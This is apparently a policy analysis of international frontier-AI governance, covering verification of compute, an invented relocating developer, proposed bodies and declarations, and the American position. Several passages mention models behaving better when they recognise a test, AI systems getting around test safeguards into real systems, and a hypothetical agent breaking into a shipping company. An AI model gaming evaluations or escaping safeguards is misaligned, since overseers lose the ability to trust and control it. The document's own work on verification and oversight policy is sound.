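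**Carbon.** Since January 2026 the EU has charged for the carbon emitted in making the steel, aluminium and some other basic materials it imports. A steelmaker therefore can't escape the EU's carbon price by moving its furnaces to Turkey and shipping the steel back. A clean mill pays little, even in a country without climate laws. According to EUbusiness, the Commission says in a review that the charge has encouraged decarbonisation abroad, but the Commission is not a neutral judge of its own policy.

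The EU's carbon border charge also missed goods further down the supply chain. A manufacturer that imported finished steel parts paid nothing on them, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the charge to more such goods from 2028, according to the law firm Linklaters. A foreign steelmaker with one clean mill and one dirty one can also send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing emissions. An AI developer could similarly offer a tested model in countries that joined the agreement and an untested one elsewhere, which is why clause 3 covers the whole group.

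### How members would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that what a company declares about its computing is true, and checking that it has no undeclared computing. The paper describes six fairly independent ways of doing this. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the data that passes between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The researchers think governments could eventually be confident in such a system, but expect that companies or states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

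Members could start with compute records, comparing a company's declared training runs with its cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use. These records show how much computing took place but not its purpose, so a company could pass off secret training as inference, the everyday running of a finished model for users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect this. When thousands of chips train a model in step, their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The method found that rhythm despite many attempts to disguise it, and over a long training run it caught most hidden training within a day. However, it needs a meter in the right building, and the result covers only training in which the chips work in step.

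Inspectors could also monitor the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides would trust to record this traffic for later checks. The design is still schematic.

Inspections are possible today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls them the most straightforward method and says they have the best precedents in other fields, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Counting the racks during a visit doesn't show what ran on them earlier. It isn't yet feasible to carry out the strictest form of audit, which would include surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring for active deception.

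Independent evaluators can only test the model they are given. A company could give them a weaker version than the one its researchers use, or the model might behave better because it recognises a test. Whistleblowers can reveal this kind of cheating without new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that their usefulness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A company that leaves most of its research to AI agents also has fewer employees who could report cheating.

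All these methods work better on a site that members know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, conclude that hidden data centres are the hardest part of the problem. They measure the size of a site in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 fit into a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed if the owner is trying to hide it. They roughly estimate that one million of the world's 20 million or so AI chips have no traceable owner.

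A site at the edge of what satellites can see is already big enough to matter. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run typically uses perhaps 40% of that:

10,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An undetected site with 10,000 chips could reach the EU's threshold in a month and California's in less than ten months. The 10,000-chip figure is uncertain because it comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may well be better at detecting such sites.

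Much of this research is about determined states. Companies are easier to watch because their lenders, auditors, former employees and customers all know something about them. But a company whose host government helps it hide would be nearly as hard to catch as the government itself.

### A company that trains outside and sells inside

Tarn is an invented company. Its founders leave Toronto for a non-member state with cheap power and no AI law, and at first the company does no business in any member state. It rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days, which would cost about $96 million at $2 per chip per hour, and trains a model with roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP. For the next six months, only Tarn's own staff and agents use the model. Then Tarn starts selling access in Canada, Europe and Japan.

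| Stage | What applies | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the chips | clause 4, if the cloud company is from a member state or the chips were exported under the agreement's conditions | everything, if a local provider uses Chinese chips or ones it bought earlier |
| Training | clause 1, if the trigger is 10^25 FLOP; the cloud company reports the run | safety tests during training, since members can't yet require them |
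| Internal use, six months | nothing directly | theft of the weights, escaped agents, and work on a successor |
| An agent breaks into a Danish shipping company in the fourth month of internal use | clause 8, if the Danes can trace the attack to Tarn | the report, because Tarn has no duty to make one |
| Sale in member states | clauses 2, 3, 6 and 7 | the successor, if Tarn has moved it to a separate company |

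During the six-month gap in the middle, nobody outside Tarn has tested the model. If Tarn had already been selling an older covered model in Canada, clause 3 would have applied from the beginning. For newcomers, members could add a look-back rule that requires a company to hand over all its test results, security records and incident reports since training began before it makes its first sale. A company that had hidden something serious would lose access to the market.

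Tarn would know about this rule in advance and needs paying customers to recover its $96 million, so it would have a reason to test early and to tell the Danes about the break-in. But the rule works only by deterrence. If the agent had shut down a power grid, excluding Tarn from the Canadian market a few months later wouldn't undo the damage. The look-back rule also wouldn't deter a company that never intends to sell its model, for instance because it uses the model to trade shares or because a government pays for it. Only the conditions on chips and cloud services would affect such a company, and only if it couldn't get chips elsewhere.

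### Trade law, small developers and incumbents

**Would the World Trade Organization allow it?** Trager and colleagues think it probably would. Trade law lets governments restrict imports when necessary to protect life and health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protectionism. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, a panel weighs how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trade law also has an exception for essential security interests.

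The last of these is the most likely problem for country-wide bans. A state that lost its certificate could reasonably argue that members should test its companies' models instead of banning them all. The separate route for individual companies would answer most of that complaint. Members would also have to apply the rules just as strictly to their own developers. It would be hard to defend a ban on Emirati companies, for example, if American ones had an exemption like the one in the minimum tax. A ruling might come late or never, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019.

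Clauses 2 to 4 are meant to remove what a company gains by relocating, but a small developer would still have to pay for compliance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has warned that even modest compliance requirements could push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight, though the paper criticises this way of thinking.

Most proposals try to spare small companies by covering only very large amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues limit their system to the use of thousands of chips for several months. But a well-funded start-up can afford to reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which by the calculation above takes about seven million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. An exemption for groups with low revenue would help, but it would also exempt some very rich newcomers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in 2024, a few months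 after its founding and before it had a product. Total spending on compute is a better test of size, because a company can't train a frontier model without that spending.

The rules would protect incumbents to some extent. A safety team of 50 people would be a serious expense for a company of 200 but a negligible one for Google. Large companies also have more influence on standards. At the Évian summit, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body. Brookings wants governments and civil society to take part in setting any such standards so that companies don't write rules that suit themselves.

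One drawback of the cloud clause is that it would give Amazon, Google and Microsoft a reason to collect detailed information about their rivals' work. These companies rent computing to developers and also build competing models, and the clause would require them to report customers' training runs. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can concentrate information and power, and suggest methods that keep the underlying data confidential. Members should at least limit the reports to the customer's identity and the amount of compute, which cloud companies already need for billing.

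## Which new bodies and agreements have been proposed, and what would they cover?

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed about ten new bodies or agreements on frontier AI since 2024, most of them in 2026. The proposals concentrate on common tests and incident reporting, two of the nine clauses that would keep companies from relocating to escape the rules. They cover the other seven only briefly or not at all. By early December 2026, governments had signed two joint declarations but had not publicly set up any of the proposed bodies.

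### Carney's technology stability board

In mid-September 2026, Mark Carney suggested modelling a new AI safety body on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting on AI safety on 18 September with ministers from the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil. On 22 September, he discussed Carney's idea with his G7 counterparts. Narcity reported that Solomon said the proposed "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do.

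On 3 December, days after the AI-enabled attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon told reporters that "we need to set something up very quickly". Asked whether the proposed board was confirmed or still theoretical, he said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, 2026). It is unclear from these remarks who would belong to the board, whether developers would have to submit their models, and what would happen to a model that failed.

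### How the Financial Stability Board works

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Ministries, central banks and regulators could use the forum to compare the risks they saw, but it did not prevent the 2008 crisis. In 2009 the G20 turned it into the FSB, with more members and a broader mandate. The FSB now coordinates the policies of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*).

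The FSB's members agree on standards by consensus, and national regulators then write them into their own rules. The FSB cannot give orders to banks or governments, but it organises peer reviews to check that regulators have done so. In these reviews, officials from other members examine one country's system or compare how all the members handle one subject, and the FSB publishes the results. Since 2011 it has published a yearly list of the roughly 30 banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. National regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

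The FSB's record is mixed. Credit Suisse was on the list when it collapsed in March 2023. The Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS instead of using the wind-up plan that regulators had prepared in line with FSB standards. The following year, an FSB peer review recommended giving the Swiss supervisor more powers and staff.

Governments have also been slow to adopt the main bank rules, written by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which works closely with the FSB. In *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity*, a policy brief for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Emerson (2026) describes differences in how the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan apply these rules as relatively marginal. That is fair for the older rules but not for the last part of the package, which the committee agreed in 2017 and which was eventually due in January 2023. Canada started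 applying it that year, Japan followed in 2024, and the EU started most of it in 2025. American regulators proposed their version in 2023 but had not adopted one two years later. The United Kingdom then postponed its start to 2027, partly to see what the Americans would do, and the EU delayed the section on trading risks for a similar reason.

A technology stability board that worked the same way would probably produce decent standards that many members adopted late. The UK and the EU delayed the bank rules for fear of putting their own banks at a disadvantage, which is also a mild case of the race to the bottom.

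### Would the financial model suit AI?

Solomon's board would test AI models before release, whereas the Financial Stability Board leaves bank inspections to national supervisors. To run these tests, Solomon's board would need its own testers, computers and access to unreleased models. Otherwise it would have to rely on national AI safety institutes, most of which can examine a model only if the developer agrees.

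FSB standards have an effect because almost every member already has a regulator that can fine a bank or take away its licence. Brookings makes this point about the Basel capital rules, which national banking regulators enforce. Among the allies, only the EU has a regulator with comparable powers over AI models. If an AI board agreed on a standard, Canada, the UK and Japan would have no regulator able to enforce it. Seers (2026) reported in *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and heads the Bank of England, told G20 ministers in August that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

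Finance also has independent central banks. Emerson reviewed ten fields of international policy and found that finance was the only one in which the Trump administration had neither withdrawn from existing bodies nor taken some other negative position. He argues that this is because the Federal Reserve, not the Treasury, represents the United States in Basel, which keeps politics out of technical work. The separation is less complete than he suggests, because the Treasury has a seat on the Financial Stability Board. But AI has no equivalent of the Federal Reserve. The American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and the White House has recently taken a closer interest in it.

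An older banking rule about relocation may be the most useful model. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its main companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and ran much of its business from London, so no supervisor could see the whole group. Regulators closed it in 1991 after discovering massive fraud. A year later, the Basel Committee agreed that one home authority should supervise each international bank, including its foreign subsidiaries. If the home authority supervised inadequately, a host country could restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

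An AI agreement would need a rule to stop developers from doing their riskiest work in foreign subsidiaries. A yearly public list of the most important developers, like the Financial Stability Board's list of systemically important banks, would establish which companies the strictest rules cover. Governments could adopt both measures before there is an international body that tests models.

The FSB is also doing some work of its own on AI, which Bailey (2026) described in October in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. The FSB's members can make banks prepare for attacks, but they do not supervise AI developers.

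### France's group within the G7

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, proposed a high-level group in which members would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought commitments from the other members at two ministerial meetings in September and October. She later told the French Senate that the United States had not been ready to join the other six in a statement and had asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe.

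On 20 October, France published only a summary in its own name, which mentions the proposed group as something to consider. France intended to try again in December. The group would probably have done the same testing work as the existing network of institutes, but closer to ministers, who can act on a bad result.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland took a different approach, asking as many leaders as possible to sign a one-page text. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September. The signatories mention AI systems that got around test safeguards and into real-world systems, a clear reference to the summer's incidents. They call for three things:

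1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

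The strongest word in the text, "mandatory", appears in the paragraph on what companies should do. Companies can promise to test their models, but only a government can require it, and no signatory undertook to pass a law. The third demand covers verification and thresholds, which goes further than anything the G7 has agreed, but the signatories only want states to explore it.

The leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed. Two of the countries, Canada and Germany, are in the G7. The United Arab Emirates is the most relevant signatory to the question of relocation, because Abu Dhabi is one of the most likely places for a developer to move its training. An Emirati minister has now endorsed mandatory testing in principle. That does not oblige the Emirates to do anything, but the other signatories can quote the text if a company asks Abu Dhabi to host it without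 rules.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, most by video link. Some signed a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which opens by stating a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, drawing on the French presidency's communiqué, reports that governments, developers and researchers are to set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the existing network of institutes. Evaluations should pay particular attention to hacking, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. Signatories commit to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format and collecting them in a public repository. They will also strengthen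 early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and study whether this needs a dedicated international mechanism.

Developers promise to inform the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight, and build in ways to interrupt a model. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

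Much of what developers promised was already in the G7's 2023 Hiroshima code. The main additions are the repository, the whistleblower channels and the work on liability. The repository could be the most useful of these, because a standard format would let readers compare models directly. That is rarely possible with the Hiroshima reports, which are long and cautiously worded.

The French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration of its kind to include company commitments. Leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the main novelty is that companies and governments signed the same text.

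Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the communiqué sets no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Signatories agreed to strengthen reporting but not to report by a deadline, so OpenAI could take as long to report another breach as it did with the Medicare one without clearly breaking the promise it made in Paris.

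Canada's position is also slightly awkward. Shortly before the meeting, Carney announced that his government would invest C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which signed the Paris Call too. That investment would give the government a reason to be lenient with the company.

### Who signed which text

Global News counted Japan among the first countries to endorse the Paris Call, but Japan did not sign. Sabah (2026), a Turkish newspaper, printed the Canadian prime minister's office's list of six countries, which does not include Japan. The German news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, based on the French presidency's announcement, gives the same six. Global News probably included Japan because its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended the meeting.

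Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the next day that it was too early to commit to a particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). His government does not seem to doubt the danger, because Prime Minister Takaichi raised the risk of losing control of frontier AI at the meeting. She also promoted the Hiroshima process, which Japan started, and said Japan was reviewing its AI law and wanted to host an AI summit soon.

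France is not on the Call for Control's official list of signatories dated 21 September, so it was not a founding signatory, and any French endorsement came later. The table shows only the first signatories of each text, and both texts remain open to new ones.

| Signed | Countries and organisations |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Call for Control only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates; the president of the European Commission |
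| Paris Call only | France |
| Paris Call, companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Paris Call, civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |
| Neither, among the G7 and Five Eyes | Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, the United States |

Canada is the only country in the G7 or the Five Eyes that signed both. The American treasury secretary and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the Paris meeting but did not sign. Burnham instead offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute and planned to put AI high on the agenda of the G20, which the United Kingdom chairs in 2027. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are not on the companies' list.

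No EU official was on the list of participants in Paris either, and the German agency wondered whether France was bypassing the EU. The EU's absence matters because the Commission, not national governments, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. As EU members, Finland, France and the Netherlands can do little to hold a developer to its Paris promises without the Commission's help.

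### The coalition that Anthropic and Google DeepMind want

At the closed lunch in Évian on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the G7's leaders to form an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes this account to CNBC, which cited anonymous sources.

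Amodei wanted members to have structured access to frontier models and to trade chips and critical components without China. They would also cooperate on intelligence and on countering AI-assisted hacking and bioterrorism. Hassabis described a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

This is the only proposal that uses chips as leverage, but its aim is to keep them from China. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi could still buy them unless the coalition also made sales conditional on safety rules. Access to models is a stronger inducement because the American government had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models five days before the lunch. That cutoff might also make the other members wonder how reliable the access would be.

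Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a looser international forum that would set accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. It would resemble the existing network of institutes, but with a wider remit. In the company briefing quoted by The Next Web, Altman did not ask for the forum to have any power to stop a release.

Two of CNBC's sources said Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. An OpenAI executive also said that leaders from other countries had accepted a possible American lead on standards. But the lunch produced no commitments, and informal agreement is weak evidence of what a government would sign. Three months later, Carney was promoting his own stability board.

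Brookings thinks the G7 should accept the executives' offer only if the resulting standards are enforceable and companies don't write them alone. It argues that companies prefer technical standards, such as protocols for communication between AI agents. It says these solve the companies' problems and let governments appear to be acting. Brookings wants standards for how companies behave, with audits to check compliance.

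Brookings is right about enforcement, but most of its examples concern competition, such as giving application developers fair access to models and computing power. A company could meet all of those requirements and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons. Brookings also discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, although they are unlikely to favor its recommendation.

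### A coalition of middle powers

Carney suggested in a speech at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should work together instead of each dealing with the great powers alone. In March he gave the Australian parliament five examples of where they could do so, one of which was digital policy and AI. He favours having different groups of countries for different subjects, which Europeans call variable geometry, over a single new institution.

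Emerson's widest list of possible members is roughly the OECD without the United States. These countries have a little over a billion inhabitants according to his table, though his text says 1.6 billion, apparently by mistake. The likely core is smaller and consists of the EU and its larger members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. He recommends that Canada and the EU draft a manifesto and that some kind of steering group coordinate the work.

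The brief devotes only a few paragraphs to AI, and in them Emerson wrongly says that Canada has an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025. The core group he describes would still have significant influence, because it includes the EU's market, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and two of the three producers of the memory that AI chips need. Nobody has proposed that the group use this influence to enforce AI safety rules.

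Canadian experts have discussed a version devoted to AI. At a June meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, speakers wanted middle powers, possibly led by Canada, to create an authority over AI companies that would be separate from both the United States and China. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* could report the remarks but not name the speakers. One policy adviser complained that little had followed from the Davos speech. The adviser said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, which was why Canada needed a coalition. Another participant had heard from staff at American developers who did not trust their own government to act and hoped middle powers would. Such staff might make good whistleblowers, but a handful of anonymous conversations does not show how common their view is.

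In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio and others called on mid-sized economies to cooperate on frontier models. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes their warning that countries without such models or the hardware to train them must choose between "dependence and weakness". The plan is more about developing AI than regulating it. It might still help with regulation, because a government with a good model of its own has less to fear if an American developer threatens to leave, but it would also add another competitor to the AI race.

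### A framework convention

The oldest of these proposals is a framework convention on global AI challenges, put forward in 2024 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research institute in Waterloo, Ontario. A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on broad aims and a regular meeting, then add binding details in separate protocols. The centre hoped this would let countries start before they agreed on everything. The convention was meant to help them share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make decisions inclusively.

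The second stage has varied widely in environmental treaties. States signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, two years later. The protocol also restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, so producers gained little by moving to one. The framework convention on climate change dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, agreed at Kyoto, took effect only in 2005, without the United States. AI is probably closer to the climate case, since a few chemical companies that could expect to have substitutes were easier to regulate than an industry that governments are counting on for economic growth.

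The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature a few months after the centre made its proposal. It covers some of the same issues but has no protocol on frontier models. Governments that like the two-stage method could negotiate such a protocol under the treaty, although the treaty's exemption for national security would be a problem.

### The proposals against the nine clauses

The table scores each proposal on the nine clauses. A dash means its proposers have published nothing on the subject, 1 means they name it as an aim or imply it, and 2 would mean they set out a rule a company could follow or break. The scores are judgements, and they measure what a proposal covers, not whether anyone will adopt it.

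| Proposal | Trigger | Market access | Whole group | Cloud and chips | Open weights | Common tests | Incident reports | Liability | Non-members | Total (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| French G7 group | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Call for Control | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
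| Paris Call | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |
| American-led coalition | – | – | – | 1 | – | 1 | – | – | 1 | 3 |
| Altman's testing forum | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Brookings' enforceable standards | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Middle-power coalition | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Framework convention | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

No proposal scores a 2 on any criterion. The two zeros are a little harsh, because the middle-power coalition is so far mainly a list of possible members and a framework convention leaves the details for later by design. The Brookings proposal scores a 1 on non-members because it calls for enforcement comparable to that used against countries that tolerate money laundering.

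Seven of the nine rows include common tests, but this apparent consensus could become a problem if a G7 group, a stability board and an American-led coalition each wrote their own standards. Developers could then choose the easiest, or spend a lot of time satisfying all three. The Paris Call sensibly builds on the existing network of institutes.

Tests and incident reports are popular because they directly address what went wrong in the summer of 2026. They are also easy to promise. A prime minister can support better testing by signing a declaration, but closing a market to a developer requires a law and a regulator, and would probably cause a dispute with Washington.

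The countries that signed the Paris Call could exert more pressure than their declaration suggests. By Emerson's figures, they have about 140 million inhabitants, most of them in rich countries. The hypothetical developer with $30 billion in sales would gain financially by complying with a safety rule if member countries provided more than 5% of its revenue. Canada, France, the Netherlands, Finland and Norway together could well account for that share of a real company's revenue. But they would have to be willing to shut out a company that broke the rule, and the three EU members would have to do so through the EU.

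The gap on open weights may exist because companies signed the text alongside governments, which made it harder to include the rules those companies most wanted to avoid. The signatories include Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish them. A duty to test popular open models before hosting them would fall first on Hugging Face, so a text that needed its signature was unlikely to include that duty. Developers also have little reason to volunteer for rules on models they never sell.

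The gap on cloud services and chips reflects the absence of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, which signed neither declaration. The Netherlands signed both and licenses ASML's exports, but a Dutch condition on new machines would take years to affect the supply of chips.

None of the nine proposals covers market access, supervision of whole corporate groups, or open weights. The first two gaps matter most for relocation. The EU's AI Act already has a market-access condition and a numerical trigger, so Canada or Australia could achieve more by copying those two provisions into national law than by founding another forum. The Act does much less about models that a company uses only internally. For those models, the banking rule that one authority must supervise the whole group is a better starting point than anything governments have proposed for AI.

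## What keeps the allies from agreeing on binding rules?

The biggest obstacle is the United States, because its government opposes international control of AI and its companies build most of the leading models. But the United States cannot veto laws in Canada, Britain or Japan, and those countries have not agreed on a binding rule among themselves either, partly because they fear American retaliation. The allies also disagree with one another, and several want AI industries of their own.

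### The American position

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The American government wanted less control than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who, as Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026), were about to ask the UN for oversight.

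Trump's main reason is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote the day before the speech, quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, agrees that the United States must not fall behind, but he also wants it to keep the ability to intervene.

This is a reasonable argument against rules that would slow American developers down a lot. British testers' figures put the best open models, some of them Chinese, four to seven months behind in hacking. A six-month delay to every American release could therefore use up most of the lead. But the allies have mostly discussed lighter duties, such as reporting incidents, which would hardly slow anyone. A duty to protect model weights against theft would help the United States stay ahead, because a rival that stole the weights would have the same model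 at once.

The administration's other main reason is innovation. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance complained in Paris that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies (Katz 2025, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, similarly told an innovation summit that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal" (Axios 2026). His audience included the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, and representatives of Germany, France and Italy. Musk's claim is wrong for frontier models, which developers can release in the EU without asking permission if they meet the AI Act's duties.

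The White House also dislikes new international bodies. An anonymous official told Politico Europe that France's proposed G7 testing group was vaguely defined and might create unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News. The complaint about vagueness is fair, since France had published very little about how the group would work. But the Americans asked the other six members to wait when they could have asked for a narrower mandate.

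The Trump administration does accept some binding rules. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that the bill had sponsors from both parties and the First Lady's support. It also counts seven other states with bills similar to California's and New York's laws on frontier developers. A future president who wanted to join an allied agreement would therefore have some American law to build on.

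The United States would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate to ratify a treaty. Presidents can make agreements with other countries without that vote, but these agreements generally can't impose new duties on companies unless Congress has passed a law to support them. The next president can also usually withdraw from them.

### The White House accord

A week after the UN speech, on 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Under it, companies that develop frontier models are to have four layers of control:

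1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

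The accord sensibly describes how a careful company would organise itself. The Hugging Face break-in lasted as long as it did partly because OpenAI's staff missed or misread earlier warnings, the sort of failure the second layer should catch.

But the accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can hire its own auditor and agree with it on what to test, so two companies could both pass while meeting very different standards.

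The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Google, Meta and xAI did not join the Paris Call six weeks later, and Meta and xAI have never filed a report under the G7's Hiroshima process. The White House can evidently get signatures that the allies can't. American participation would therefore be valuable even in an agreement that required little at first.

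### Signs of movement

The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, though he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has been the administration's most active official on international cooperation. He criticised AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). On 20 September he had proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The United States therefore offered a rival a form of incident sharing in the same season that it held back from a French plan to share incidents among allies.

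Bessent also joined the November video meeting that produced the Paris Call. dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* (2026) lists him with the British, Canadian and Japanese leaders, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak. Since the United States would not sign even this, it is unlikely to accept a binding rule soon. Still, having a senior minister join and listen is a change from February 2025, when Vance came to Paris to lecture.

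The G7 Research Group is more hopeful, because Trump was present when the G7 made its AI commitments in 2018 and 2025 and agreed to every one. That account is generous about 2018, since Trump withdrew his support for the leaders' communiqué hours after leaving the summit in Quebec because Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had criticised American tariffs. The quarrel had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how easily a trade dispute can upset an agreement on something else.

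### The June access ban

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable has safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking, while Mythos lacks some of these and went only to selected users. The Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known American use of those powers on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

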